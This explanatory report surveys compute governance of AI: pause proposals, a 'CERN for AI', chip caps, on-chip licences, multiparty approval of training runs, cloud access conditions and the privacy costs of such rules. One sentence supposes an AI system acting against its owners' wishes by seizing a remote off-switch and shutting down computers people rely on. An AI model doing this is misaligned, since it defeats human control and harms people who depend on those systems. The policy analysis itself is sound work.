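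Amodei made his own proposal in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he first wants permanent outside evaluators in AI companies, then common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with other governments. He supports chip controls mainly to keep China from overtaking the United States during a slowdown.

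Whether China would overtake the United States is a key question for any American slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 analysis, estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. They train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that others have already proved, so they would have less to learn from if American developers slowed down.

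A company that gives up much of its compute also loses less than one might expect. In the earlier scaling-law example, with b = 0.05, halving the compute of a training run raises the model's loss by only about 3.5%. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' inputs would cost the US some of its lead, but probably not all of it. This estimate depends on many factors, and it is less likely to hold for a long or severe slowdown than for a short one.

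In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a more drastic idea, a "hardwired pause". Two of them, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to Nautilus. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that run existing models efficiently but lack some of the operations that training needs. Some could have the weights of one approved model built in. Older chips would stay under supervision until the new ones replaced them.

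The plan sets a quota of zero on one type of chip, so people could keep benefiting from existing AI while frontier development stopped. It assumes that the United States and China both want a pause and can each verify that the other is complying. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part. Developers could also weaken the pause by running inference for longer, which would get somewhat better results from old weights, though not a new generation of models.

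### A "CERN for AI"

The last allocation mechanism is a joint international project, usually called "CERN for AI" after the European particle physics laboratory that governments fund together because few could afford its machines alone. The International Space Station and ITER, a fusion reactor project, work in a similar way. All three have involved cooperation between rivals. ITER's members, for example, include the United States, China and Russia. A large AI cluster is also expensive, and countries could share the cost of building and running one.

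Sastry and colleagues distinguish several versions with different purposes:

- a general facility that provides compute for any large AI research project
- a "CERN for Frontier AI" that trains frontier models safely and shares the benefits
- a "CERN for AI for Good" that works on public goods such as clean energy and medical research
- a "CERN for AI Safety" that studies how AI systems behave and how people can control them

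The authors argue that a private company loses legitimacy when its decisions begin to affect humanity as a whole, and that a joint project to train frontier models would have more legitimacy if accountable governments from every region ran it. A single project might also be cheaper to secure than many separate companies, and it could stop if any member raised a serious concern. But the authors concede that separate developers might discover better safety methods by trying different things.

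Members would also have to agree on who could use the finished model. The project could keep the weights and sell access over the internet, or send them to licensed organisations in each country. Those organisations would then need extremely strong security. The project might publish a model's weights once more capable models existed and the risk seemed low.

Rival countries could build trust in steps, each increasing its investment in the joint project as the others did and withholding money if something worried it. Larger contributions would give each side less to fear because they would leave the other with less compute for a secret project. If two countries could each afford 100 units of compute, contributions of 10 each would leave either with up to 90 for a secret project, while contributions of 80 would leave at most 20. This reasoning works only if each country has a good idea of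 what the other can afford, so the project would still depend on the kind of visibility that a chip registry might provide.

The same concentration could be dangerous. The authors write that the project might be one of the most radical expansions in the power of international organisations, and that in the worst case an oppressive government could take control of the technology. They find no agreement on how to govern the project, and doubt that existing proposals resolve the question satisfactorily.

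*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by the researchers who proposed the hardwired pause, revives part of the idea of a CERN for AI. It suggests that cooperating states could set up "internationally governed scientific preserves" for chips that can train models. These preserves would exist while factories had stopped making such chips for everyone else, whereas CERN does not depend on a ban on other particle accelerators. Whoever governed the preserves would decide almost alone which new frontier models the world got, so it would be even harder to postpone deciding how to govern them.

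## Enforcement through chips and cloud providers

Allocation requires officials to judge buyers before they have used the chips. Most buyers do a mixture of useful, harmless and occasionally harmful work, and some of those whom officials refuse will get chips anyway. Sastry and colleagues therefore add a third capacity, enforcement, which is a regulator's ability to prevent or respond to rule violations.

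Regulators can already fine or prosecute violators, and they can stop them from getting more chips. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" argues that adding technical enforcement has several advantages. For example, a limit built into a chip keeps working wherever the chip goes and whoever owns it. Automatic enforcement also makes a penalty much more likely to follow a violation. Without it, the paper warns, deterring dangerous AI development could require a very large and costly enforcement effort, including physical force or the threat of it.

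Technical limits could also be narrower than a ban on sales. Export controls keep an advanced chip from a Chinese hospital as well as from a military laboratory, because American officials can't see how an exported chip is used. If the chip could not join a very large cluster, officials might allow the hospital to buy it. But no mechanism can distinguish good AI from bad. A chip can at most enforce a specific rule, such as a block on training models on biological data.

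Anyone who runs a data centre can replace its software, but changing a finished chip is difficult and expensive. The authors therefore expect limits in hardware to hold up better than limits in software, though perhaps not forever against a state that has the chips. Software limits, however, are easier to update when the rules change.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" describes technical enforcement as "highly speculative", because nobody has shown that the mechanisms would work or withstand attack. It leaves out many of the engineering details and warns that any addition to a chip may create a new security hole. It also calls for ordinary enforcement to continue alongside the mechanisms, partly so that someone checks whether they still work.

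Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy covers hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and gives each one of four ratings for how developed it is. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear way to build them. Ansari based the ratings on published work, chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, and did not test any hardware himself.

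### Compute caps

A compute cap would limit how many chips can work closely together. Presumably the manufacturer, under a regulator's rules, would approve a group of chips, often called a pod. Chips in the pod would exchange data at full speed, but their links to any chip outside it would be too slow for several pods to train one large model efficiently.

The size of the pod determines what its owner can train. On the assumptions used earlier, training GPT-4 would take one H100 about 2,100 years. An isolated pod of 256 chips would need more than eight years, and a pod of 2,000 chips about 13 months.

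When the US Bureau of Industry and Security revised its chip export rules, it asked for comments on technical ways to stop AI chips from working together in large numbers to train powerful models. One proposal that followed would limit communication outside a pod of chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second. Executive Order 14110 counted a cluster as large only if its networking was faster than 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second.

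The limit would appeal to chipmakers because they could keep selling in markets that an export ban would close. Gamers would lose nothing, because games do not run better on hundreds of linked chips, and a company running a copy of a large model usually needs only a few dozen. The limit would hinder other work that spreads one job over many chips, which can include climate simulation, molecular simulation and financial modelling. A university that bought two pods could not combine them for such a job. Owners might also need permission to replace a broken chip, since the new one would not belong to the approved group.

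Regulators would have to find a speed slow enough to prevent frontier training but fast enough for legitimate scientific computing. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what that speed would be, or whether it exists. Sastry and colleagues had also left the choice of speed limit to further research.

Better methods of distributed training make the choice harder. A full update to GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, is 350 gigabytes, which would take nearly six minutes to send between two pods over a single link at 1 gigabyte per second. A developer who did this after every training step would make almost no progress. But the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, a language model trained across several continents, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a six-minute exchange would lengthen the training by about 15%, even if the chips sat idle during it.

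This example ignores the loss of quality that can come from exchanging updates so rarely, and INTELLECT-1 was far smaller than a frontier model. It still suggests that a cap designed around the training methods of 2024 could become much less effective without anyone altering a chip. A regulator could lower the limit further, but that would harm scientific users more.

Ansari rates caps on cluster size as speculative when they are built into chips. The H100 already has very fast links within a small group of chips, but no chip restricts its outside links for governance. He rates caps enforced through the surrounding infrastructure as near-term. These would be easier to change if training methods improved, but would work only in data centres that a regulator can supervise.

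Treaty designers still favor limits on the speed of links between chips, which appear in five of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. One of the five is the white paper on a "Compute Pause Button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, although they call the long-term value of such limits "increasingly questionable".

### Licences on the chip

Remote enforcement would let a regulator change a chip's restrictions after the sale, unlike a compute cap, which is fixed at the factory. Sastry and colleagues describe a small extra processor on the AI chip that holds a digital certificate cryptographically signed by the regulator. The regulator would renew the certificate periodically, and the chip's manufacturer could handle the administration. If the certificate expired or was invalid, the chip would slow down or stop.

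A more detailed design by Petrie, which Ansari summarises, shows how the renewal could work. The factory builds a public key into the chip, and the regulator keeps the matching secret key. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the regulator with its request for a licence. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for that request, and the chip uses its public key to check the signature. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence.

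In Petrie's design, a licence grants a set amount of computing. Each operation reduces the allowance, and when it reaches zero the chip needs a new licence. An allowance of about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations would last 30 days on an H100 running at full speed, or 60 days at half speed. Thousands of small circuits spread over the chip would each check the licence and control a piece of essential logic. Without a valid licence, these circuits would stop and the chip would start making errors.

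Each circuit needs at most 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that this estimate is too low, because protecting such small circuits properly would take more space than the published design allows.

Such a chip stops working unless its licence is renewed, so a regulator can disable a smuggled chip without finding it or sending it a command. Honest owners' chips would also stop if the licensing service failed for long enough. Monthly licences would give the service up to a month to recover but would also let a diverted chip run for up to a month. Weekly licences would shorten both periods.

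In a scheme from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, a chip with an expired licence would keep 1% of its performance rather than stop completely. A cluster of 20,000 H100s with expired licences would have the computing power of 200, and would take more than ten years to train GPT-4 instead of 39 days. The owner could still run small jobs, so refusing a licence by mistake would do somewhat less harm.

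Some of the necessary technology is already on sale. The H100 has secret keys that Nvidia sets during manufacture, and it starts only with software that carries a valid signature. It also supports remote attestation, which lets a chip prove to a distant party what it is or what it is running. Cloud customers use these features to check that their data are safe on someone else's machine. RAND also points to Intel On Demand, which lets owners of Intel processors pay to unlock features after purchase.

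These products show that a manufacturer can make a chip's functions depend on a licence. But their customers want the service, unlike a smuggler or an unwilling state. The H100's attestation also worked only on single chips when Petrie and colleagues assessed it, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would cover groups of chips. Frontier training uses many thousands of chips, so a regulator could not yet have used the feature to check a whole training run.

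Ansari rates attestation that builds on these commercial features as near-term. He rates the versions that would matter for a treaty, and off-switches in the chip itself, as "requires R&D". Barnett and colleagues, whom he cites, found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. He also rates the political prospects of remote disabling as "speculative". Even if engineers succeed, the chips already in data centres would keep working without licences for years.

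Inspectors who control a data centre can have the operator cut the electricity, so on-chip licences would be most useful for chips that nobody supervises, such as smuggled ones.

Sastry and colleagues think remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and then only in a narrow set of cases, such as when a regulator must act very quickly. A criminal, or an AI system acting against its owners' wishes, might get control of the mechanism and shut down computers that people depend on, which could cause large financial losses and sometimes endanger lives.

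### Industry opposition and Foster's proposal

Nvidia made much the same point in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's graphics chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He said they are used in machines such as medical scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and supercomputers. He argued that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025).

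Reber also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that would have let officials obtain the keys to people's calls. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, before Reber's post China's internet regulator had claimed that the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market under the export rules, contained a backdoor, and had demanded documents about it. Nvidia denied this. The dispute helps explain why Nvidia was so emphatic, since buyers have good reason to avoid chips they suspect a foreign government can switch off.

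Reber's example of medical scanners is a weak argument against the mechanism Sastry and colleagues had in mind, which would apply to high-end data-centre chips. His post also objects to switches that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but an owner would know about a licensing scheme from the day of purchase. His argument about hackers is much stronger. A secret key that can authorise every advanced chip is an obvious target, and data centres increasingly run services that hospitals and governments rely on. Sastry and colleagues accept that this risk is a real drawback.

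Trade associations have focused on the location checks in the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that hasty laws on unproven security features could undermine global trust in American chips. CCIA and other technology industry groups asked Congress to evaluate the proposed methods with industry and NIST, the government's standards institute, before requiring any of them.

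*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, claims that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The wording it quotes says only that the act may not be construed as requiring them, which would leave companies free to add them voluntarily. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed would still have the Commerce Department study additional methods, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial in favour of the bill, so opponents can reasonably worry about what might follow.

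Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, wants more than it requires. Foster, who designed chips during his career as a physicist, told Reuters in May 2025 that he planned a bill directing American regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for stopping chips from starting up without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act, which he then co-sponsored, covers only tracking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* describes blocking startup as much harder technically. Foster said in May that he would discuss startup blocking with manufacturers.

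Foster returned to the idea in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. It is unclear from the article whether an unlicensed chip would be unable to run at all, as in the 2025 plan, or only unable to join a network. The second version would be easier to build but would do less to restrict a chip kept offline.

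According to Foster, Nvidia privately considered location checks feasible, which is a reason for some scepticism when the industry calls a requirement impossible. But Nvidia's representatives were not discussing licences, so Foster's account is not evidence about those. Ansari, who does not work for a chipmaker, also finds licences immature.

Even if the technical objections are resolved, a political one may remain. A few countries make advanced chips or control the technology for making them, so their governments would control the off switches and other countries would depend on them. Ansari expects many states to refuse this arrangement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, works with its members' consent and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Petrie and colleagues, who support remote enforcement mechanisms, concede that fully automatic compliance checks on the chip are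 "unlikely to be feasible", partly because states would see them as a violation of sovereignty. They suggest having several governments share control.

### Multiparty control

Sastry and colleagues' third mechanism applies this idea to the start of a training run. Several parties would each hold a cryptographic key, and the chips would begin a large job only after all of them had signed it. A developer would submit its plans for the parties to examine, and any of them could stop the run by refusing to sign. The authors also mention large inference jobs as candidates for this control.

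The report compares requiring several parties to approve a training run with permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person to act before anyone can use them. Both are meant to prevent one person from causing a disaster by mistake or on purpose, but the comparison fits less well in practice. The government that owns a weapon chooses who can unlock it, while a developer would have to wait for outsiders. A country also hopes never to unlock its weapons, but developers start new computing jobs all the time, so the rule would have to exempt nearly everything except the largest runs. The chips would then need a way to detect those runs, and nobody has a reliable one that works without the owner's help.

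The authors leave open who would hold the keys. They suggest government regulators, independent auditors or an international body, and say the holders should have good reasons to judge the risk accurately. Petrie and colleagues propose requiring approval from all, or a majority, of a defined group of governments.

Requiring every keyholder to approve a run would stop more dangerous runs than requiring a majority, but it could also block many harmless ones. Suppose seven keyholders decide independently, and each would approve a harmless run 90% of the time. If all seven must approve, the run goes ahead only 48% of the time. If four are enough, it almost always does. Now suppose the run is dangerous, and each keyholder has a 60% chance of noticing and refusing. Requiring all seven approvals blocks the run 99.8% of the time, while requiring four blocks it only 71% of the time. These probabilities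 are invented, and real governments would influence one another's decisions.

The mechanism limits a developer's power to act alone, but it gives keyholders a great deal of power, which they might use to refuse for bad reasons. A government could veto a rival's model to protect its own companies, or demand something unrelated in return for its signature. Sastry and colleagues note that giving many groups a veto has blocked good projects in other fields, including some that served the aims the vetoes were meant to protect.

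The keyholders need enough information to judge a run, and some of it will be commercially secret. The authors hope that zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods for proving a statement without revealing anything else, could help. Such a proof could show, for example, that a planned run stays below a certain size. Shavit, who studied how to check training after the fact, judged these proofs too inefficient for large training runs. A proof about a few facts in a plan might need much less computing, but it would also give the keyholders much less information.

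Ansari rates multiparty control as speculative and reports that no prototype exists. Designers would have to decide how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, and what happens if one of them does not respond. At the report's price of $5.60 per chip-hour, a delay that left a cluster of 20,000 H100s idle for a day would waste about $2.7 million.

Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare require an authority to approve training in advance. A regulator could do this without special chips by issuing ordinary permits and punishing anyone who trained without one, but it would have to detect the unpermitted training.

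### Conditional access to cloud computing

The report's last mechanism, digital norm enforcement, needs no new hardware, because cloud providers already control what their customers can use. A regulator could set a condition for large-scale access, and the provider would apply it. In the report's example, a developer must submit the results of an audit before releasing a model on a large scale. If the developer later seems to have broken the rules, the provider can restrict its access at once.

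Restricting access through cloud providers is more flexible than deciding who may buy chips. A chip is hard to take back once sold, but a provider can reduce a customer's computing power and restore it days later. The provider could also allow a customer a fixed total instead of refusing access altogether.

Sastry and colleagues don't want cloud providers to decide which customers qualify for access, because providers earn money from every customer they accept, which gives them a reason to be too lenient. Regulators would decide instead, and providers would supply the technical means to enforce the decisions. Internet companies already play this role when they take down illegal online drug markets.

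Ansari rates access control by cloud providers as currently deployable, the only one of the four mechanisms to get his highest rating without qualification. Providers already suspend accounts and limit the number of chips a customer can rent. However, the rating covers the ability to refuse access, and the conditions for granting it, such as audits, are less well developed. Brundage and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, describe four levels of assurance for AI audits and consider the highest, which aims to detect active deception, not yet feasible.

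The American rule on remote access to AI chips, which took effect in November 2026, is the closest real example of this kind of enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets the conditions, and data centre operators check their customers. Wright (2026), in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*, writes that the administration wanted to cut off Chinese companies without ruining American companies' overseas business. Operators must examine what customers do as well as who owns them, according to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, which relays a TechCrunch report from before the rule came out.

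The rule depends mainly on who the customer is, and not at all on how carefully anyone tests their models. The report called for enforcement to focus on what people do with compute, which the rule does only in its exception for recommendation systems. The rule shows that a government can make foreign operators responsible for checking their customers, but there is no evidence yet of how well they will do it.

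Nvidia has accepted this form of control more readily than switches built into its chips. In late November it said it would carry out the new rule, and CBS News reported that it supports a law that would give the rule an explicit legal basis. It may have partly commercial reasons, because the data centres do most of the checking and the chips remain the same for every buyer.

Conditions on cloud access, like cloud reporting, are weakest where a developer owns its data centre. A regulator could extend the conditions to such a company, but the company would then have to enforce them by cutting off its own engineers' access.

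## Falling compute requirements and small dangerous models

Chip licences, compute caps and conditions on cloud access only affect people who need many chips. Sastry and colleagues write that compute governance works best when an AI capability takes a lot of compute to reach, compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre. Large data centres are less common than small ones, more expensive to build, easier to find, and more likely to host big training runs.

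"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" acknowledges that all three conditions are getting weaker. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, so a model of a given ability takes fewer operations to train each year. A dollar also buys more operations each year, and developers are learning to spread a training run over several sites. The report leaves open whether these trends will last. It does not expect a new kind of computer to change this soon, since quantum computers are probably distant and poorly suited to training AI. But while the trends continue, any fixed level of ability becomes somewhat harder to govern every year.

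### Fixed capabilities and the frontier

Their reason for thinking compute governance can still work comes from a simple model of how AI abilities spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, follow a developer's money through two steps:

performance = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute, fₕ converts money into operations (hardware price-performance), and fₐ converts operations into a model's performance (algorithmic efficiency). Both fₕ and fₐ improve over time. In 2017, for example, training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Chips whose value for money doubles every two years explain only a factor of four in that 200-fold fall, so most of it probably came from better algorithms and more specialised hardware.

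A given level of performance therefore costs less to reach, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and the same money buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), in which Tucker and colleagues applied them to training data.

If total efficiency improves tenfold a year and a new ability first costs $500 million to train, a company with $5 million could train it two years later, and a person with $5,000 could after five years. But by then, a developer still spending $500 million would get what $50 trillion would have bought at the start. The biggest spenders therefore reach new abilities, including dangerous ones, before everyone else.

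Real developers depart from this model in ways that mostly help the leaders. The largest companies have raised their spending faster than others, and they increasingly keep their best algorithms secret. But performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so even the richest developer has almost no advantage at that task.

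Sastry and colleagues conclude that regulators can keep using compute to govern the most capable models as long as larger training runs keep producing better ones. Their example was a hypothetical GPT-5 that would need more compute than GPT-4. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that the real GPT-5 took about three times as much compute as GPT-4, though probably less than GPT-4.5.

How much protection compute governance gives depends on whether the danger comes from one country's lead over another or from anyone reaching a particular level of capability. Compute will remain a useful way to influence the gap between two countries, which matters to a government worried about a rival's military advantage. It is less useful for preventing a model from helping someone make a pathogen, because that danger depends on an absolute level of ability, which takes less compute to reach each year.

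### How quickly the requirement falls

A compute requirement takes log 10 ÷ log r years to fall tenfold, where r is the yearly improvement in efficiency. Estimates of r vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the pre-training compute needed for a given ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post giving its author's personal view, estimates about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, estimates 16-fold or about 60-fold, depending on how one averages the data.

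| Yearly improvement | Basis | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²³ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | An intermediate value, for illustration | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI newsletter's best guess | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 16-fold | MIRI's median | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 0.6 | 1.7 |

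These figures don't account for falling hardware prices. If the computing a dollar buys also doubles every 2.1 years, the cost of a given ability falls tenfold in about 1.6 years, instead of 2.1, at the slowest rate in the table.

The threefold figure is less well supported than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that nearly agree: a halving time of eight months (about 2.8-fold a year) from Epoch AI, a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, and a threefold figure from Gundlach and colleagues. But Gundlach and colleagues based their figure on the prices people pay to use models, not on the compute needed to train them.

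For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, the MIRI author listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line through those models to estimate how fast the requirement fell. Each line has only a few models, and the estimates vary widely. At one score the requirement fell nearly 30,000-fold a year, and at the next it fell twofold. The author expects a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

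One reader objected that *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* relied on two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, that had used unusually large amounts of compute for their results. When the author recalculated without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16, and the reader withdrew the objection. He still thought the method overstated progress, partly because newer models do better on benchmarks than in real use. The two disagreed much less about the rate itself, since the author forecast a 20-fold fall in compute requirements over the following year and the reader forecast about a 13-fold one.

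The MIRI figures measure how quickly others catch up, which can be faster than progress at the frontier. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Some of the measured gain comes from reasoning models, which move part of the computation from training to inference.

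Small developers may not get the full benefit of better algorithms. The Epoch AI newsletter describes experiments comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. If the pattern continues at larger scales, the same discovery helps a rich developer more than a poor one, contrary to the simplest version of Pilz and colleagues' model. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, far below any frontier run.

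I would use threefold as a cautious figure and tenfold as a reasonable guess.

### How much time governance buys

Capabilities often spread faster through published model weights than through gains in efficiency. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been clearly better. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score outright increases the lag to six months.

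Both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers put more effort into the public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI also cannot score models that leading companies have not released. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

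More efficient training and open release can together make a capable model widely available. In January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 came out, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's index to GPT-5's 150, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eleventh of the speculative figure for GPT-5 and below the European threshold. At the report's prices, that would cost about $30 million. Few people could afford to train such a model, but anyone can download it and cheaply remove its safeguards with further training.

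For general-purpose models, controls on frontier training currently seem to provide about four to eight months before a comparable model becomes public. That period would lengthen if open-weight developers fell further behind or stopped publishing. Models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips, which the report leaves uncontrolled, come later. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that they matched the frontier within a year.

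A few months can be enough to fix software. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. The model did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Closed models had reached a similar general level of cyber ability half a year earlier, so browser makers could probably have used that time to test their process and send out fixes sooner.

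Other preparations take much longer. Ansari counts gains in algorithmic efficiency among the main threats to compute governance, and warns that the chip supply chain may stay concentrated only for about as long as the most useful chip-based controls take to arrive. On the timetable given earlier, enough chips with built-in counters would be in use by mid-2032 at the earliest. If efficiency improved only threefold a year from the end of 2026, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2.4 × 10²³ by mid-2032. Counters on large clusters would still help to govern the frontier models of 2032, but they would come too late for the frontier models of 2026.

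### Narrow models

Some capabilities never needed much compute. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It beat human experts, and its training took fewer than 10²³ operations, less than 1/200 of the estimate for GPT-4's training. Specialised models can perform this well with little compute because they learn one task from high-quality data.

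Under the report's assumptions, 256 H100s could do 10²³ operations in about 15 days. They would draw about a third of a megawatt, far below the size at which satellite searches have worked reliably. Running the finished model takes even less computing power, since a user may need only a handful of predictions.

AlphaFold 2 shows that a narrow model can perform extremely well with little compute, but predicting a protein's shape is a long way from making a weapon, so it does not show that such a model could cause a catastrophe. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" discusses only what would follow if low-compute models could cause significant harm. Pilz and colleagues think that models predicting how viral proteins interact with their hosts could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and might not need much compute. They still expect most dangerous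 capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

Heim and Koessler say that rules outside the regime for general-purpose models can partly address risky low-compute models. Screening orders for genetic material would be an example, since it works the same way whether a customer's design came from a model trained with 10²² operations or from a textbook.

### Whether or when

Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute governance may influence "not whether but *when*" a capability becomes available, as well as to whom and for what purpose. As a research question, they ask how far this is true and what governments could do to make society more resilient before the capability spreads.

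Whether compute controls prevent access to a capability or only delay it depends partly on how fast compute requirements fall, and published estimates vary too widely to settle the question. The Epoch AI newsletter found figures as low as 1.1-fold a year. At that rate a tenfold fall would take 24 years, and a government that controlled frontier compute would in practice decide whether most people ever got a capability. At tenfold a year, it would decide only who had it for the first year or so. Recent evidence favours the faster rates, so controls seem more likely to delay access to general-purpose models than to prevent it, unless governments also prevent the release and theft of weights. Controls on large clusters may not even delay access to narrow models that a university can train.

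A delay is most useful if someone can build a defence in that time. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" discusses whether the compute needed for different capabilities could help show if attack or defence has the advantage. Pilz and colleagues are hopeful about cybersecurity, where a leading developer can use a better model, or run many more copies of it, to find weaknesses before attackers do. They are less hopeful about biology, since even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Where attack has the advantage, Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of restricting a capability before it spreads.

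Either plan requires someone to notice the capability early. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers who don't test their models rigorously may miss a dangerous ability until the model is widely available, including to people who would misuse it. If a developer takes six months to discover what its model can do, and an open-weight rival is six months behind, the rival will have caught up by then, leaving no time to prepare.

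## Privacy, concentration of power and the proposed guardrails

As algorithms improve, dangerous abilities require less compute, so a government that wants to keep controlling them has to monitor smaller and smaller users. Sastry and colleagues don't want governments to go that far, because they think compute governance can itself do serious harm. The power to deny chips to a reckless developer could also help a government suppress dissent or help large companies keep out competitors. The paper describes several such harms and proposes five guardrails.

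### The harms

People now bank, see doctors and argue about politics through computers, so anyone who can monitor computing can learn a good deal about their private lives. The paper gives the example of requiring cloud providers to report customers who use a lot of compute, which could reveal sensitive information about companies or individuals. Most of the proposed visibility mechanisms concern companies that develop models, not consumers. But cloud customers already have to trust their provider not to steal their work, and will find it harder to do so if the law requires the provider to look more closely at what they do.

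Official records can also leak. Frontier companies increasingly keep their training compute secret, and at some of them only a few employees may know the details a regulator wants. If a leaked file showed that a model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a rival would learn that matching the run would cost roughly $260 million in computing, on the report's assumptions about price and utilisation.

Rules on computing could slow the economy too. Sastry and colleagues cite an official estimate that the digital economy makes up 10% of US GDP, and attribute much of its growth to people's freedom to start most computing projects without asking permission. They write that a sceptic of customer checks might object that a threshold affecting only giant companies today will cover a sizeable part of the industry as everyone uses more compute. Kumar and Manning's forecast that many more models will cross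 10²⁶ operations by 2028 gives this objection some support.

The most serious harm would come from central control over a resource that most of the economy needs. For example, the paper suggests that a regulator could work with a cloud provider to shut down a model that caused an accident. A government could use the same power against a model its opponents relied on, and the paper says states would need strong procedural limits on that power. Private companies already have some of it. A few cloud providers could refuse customers for political reasons, much as social media companies restrict speech, though the authors saw no sign of this in 2024.

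These dangers come from the same properties that make compute governable. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on collective control of AI, argues that a resource that is easy to measure and withhold tends to end up under the control of a few unless someone deliberately pools it. Ansari adds that countries that lack their own advanced computing have little chance of using compute to influence AI, and that some governments suspect that the approach is "AI protectionism". He calls the tensions over privacy and sovereignty "structural, not incidental", and thinks better engineering alone cannot resolve them.

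### Leaving small users alone

Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale AI computing and chips not designed for AI from many of the controls they discuss. This would rule out, for example, a registry of gaming graphics cards or a licensing requirement for a university's small cluster.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" supports limiting rules to data-centre AI chips with an estimate that they made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022. Such rules would leave nearly all high-end chips unaffected, including those in phones.

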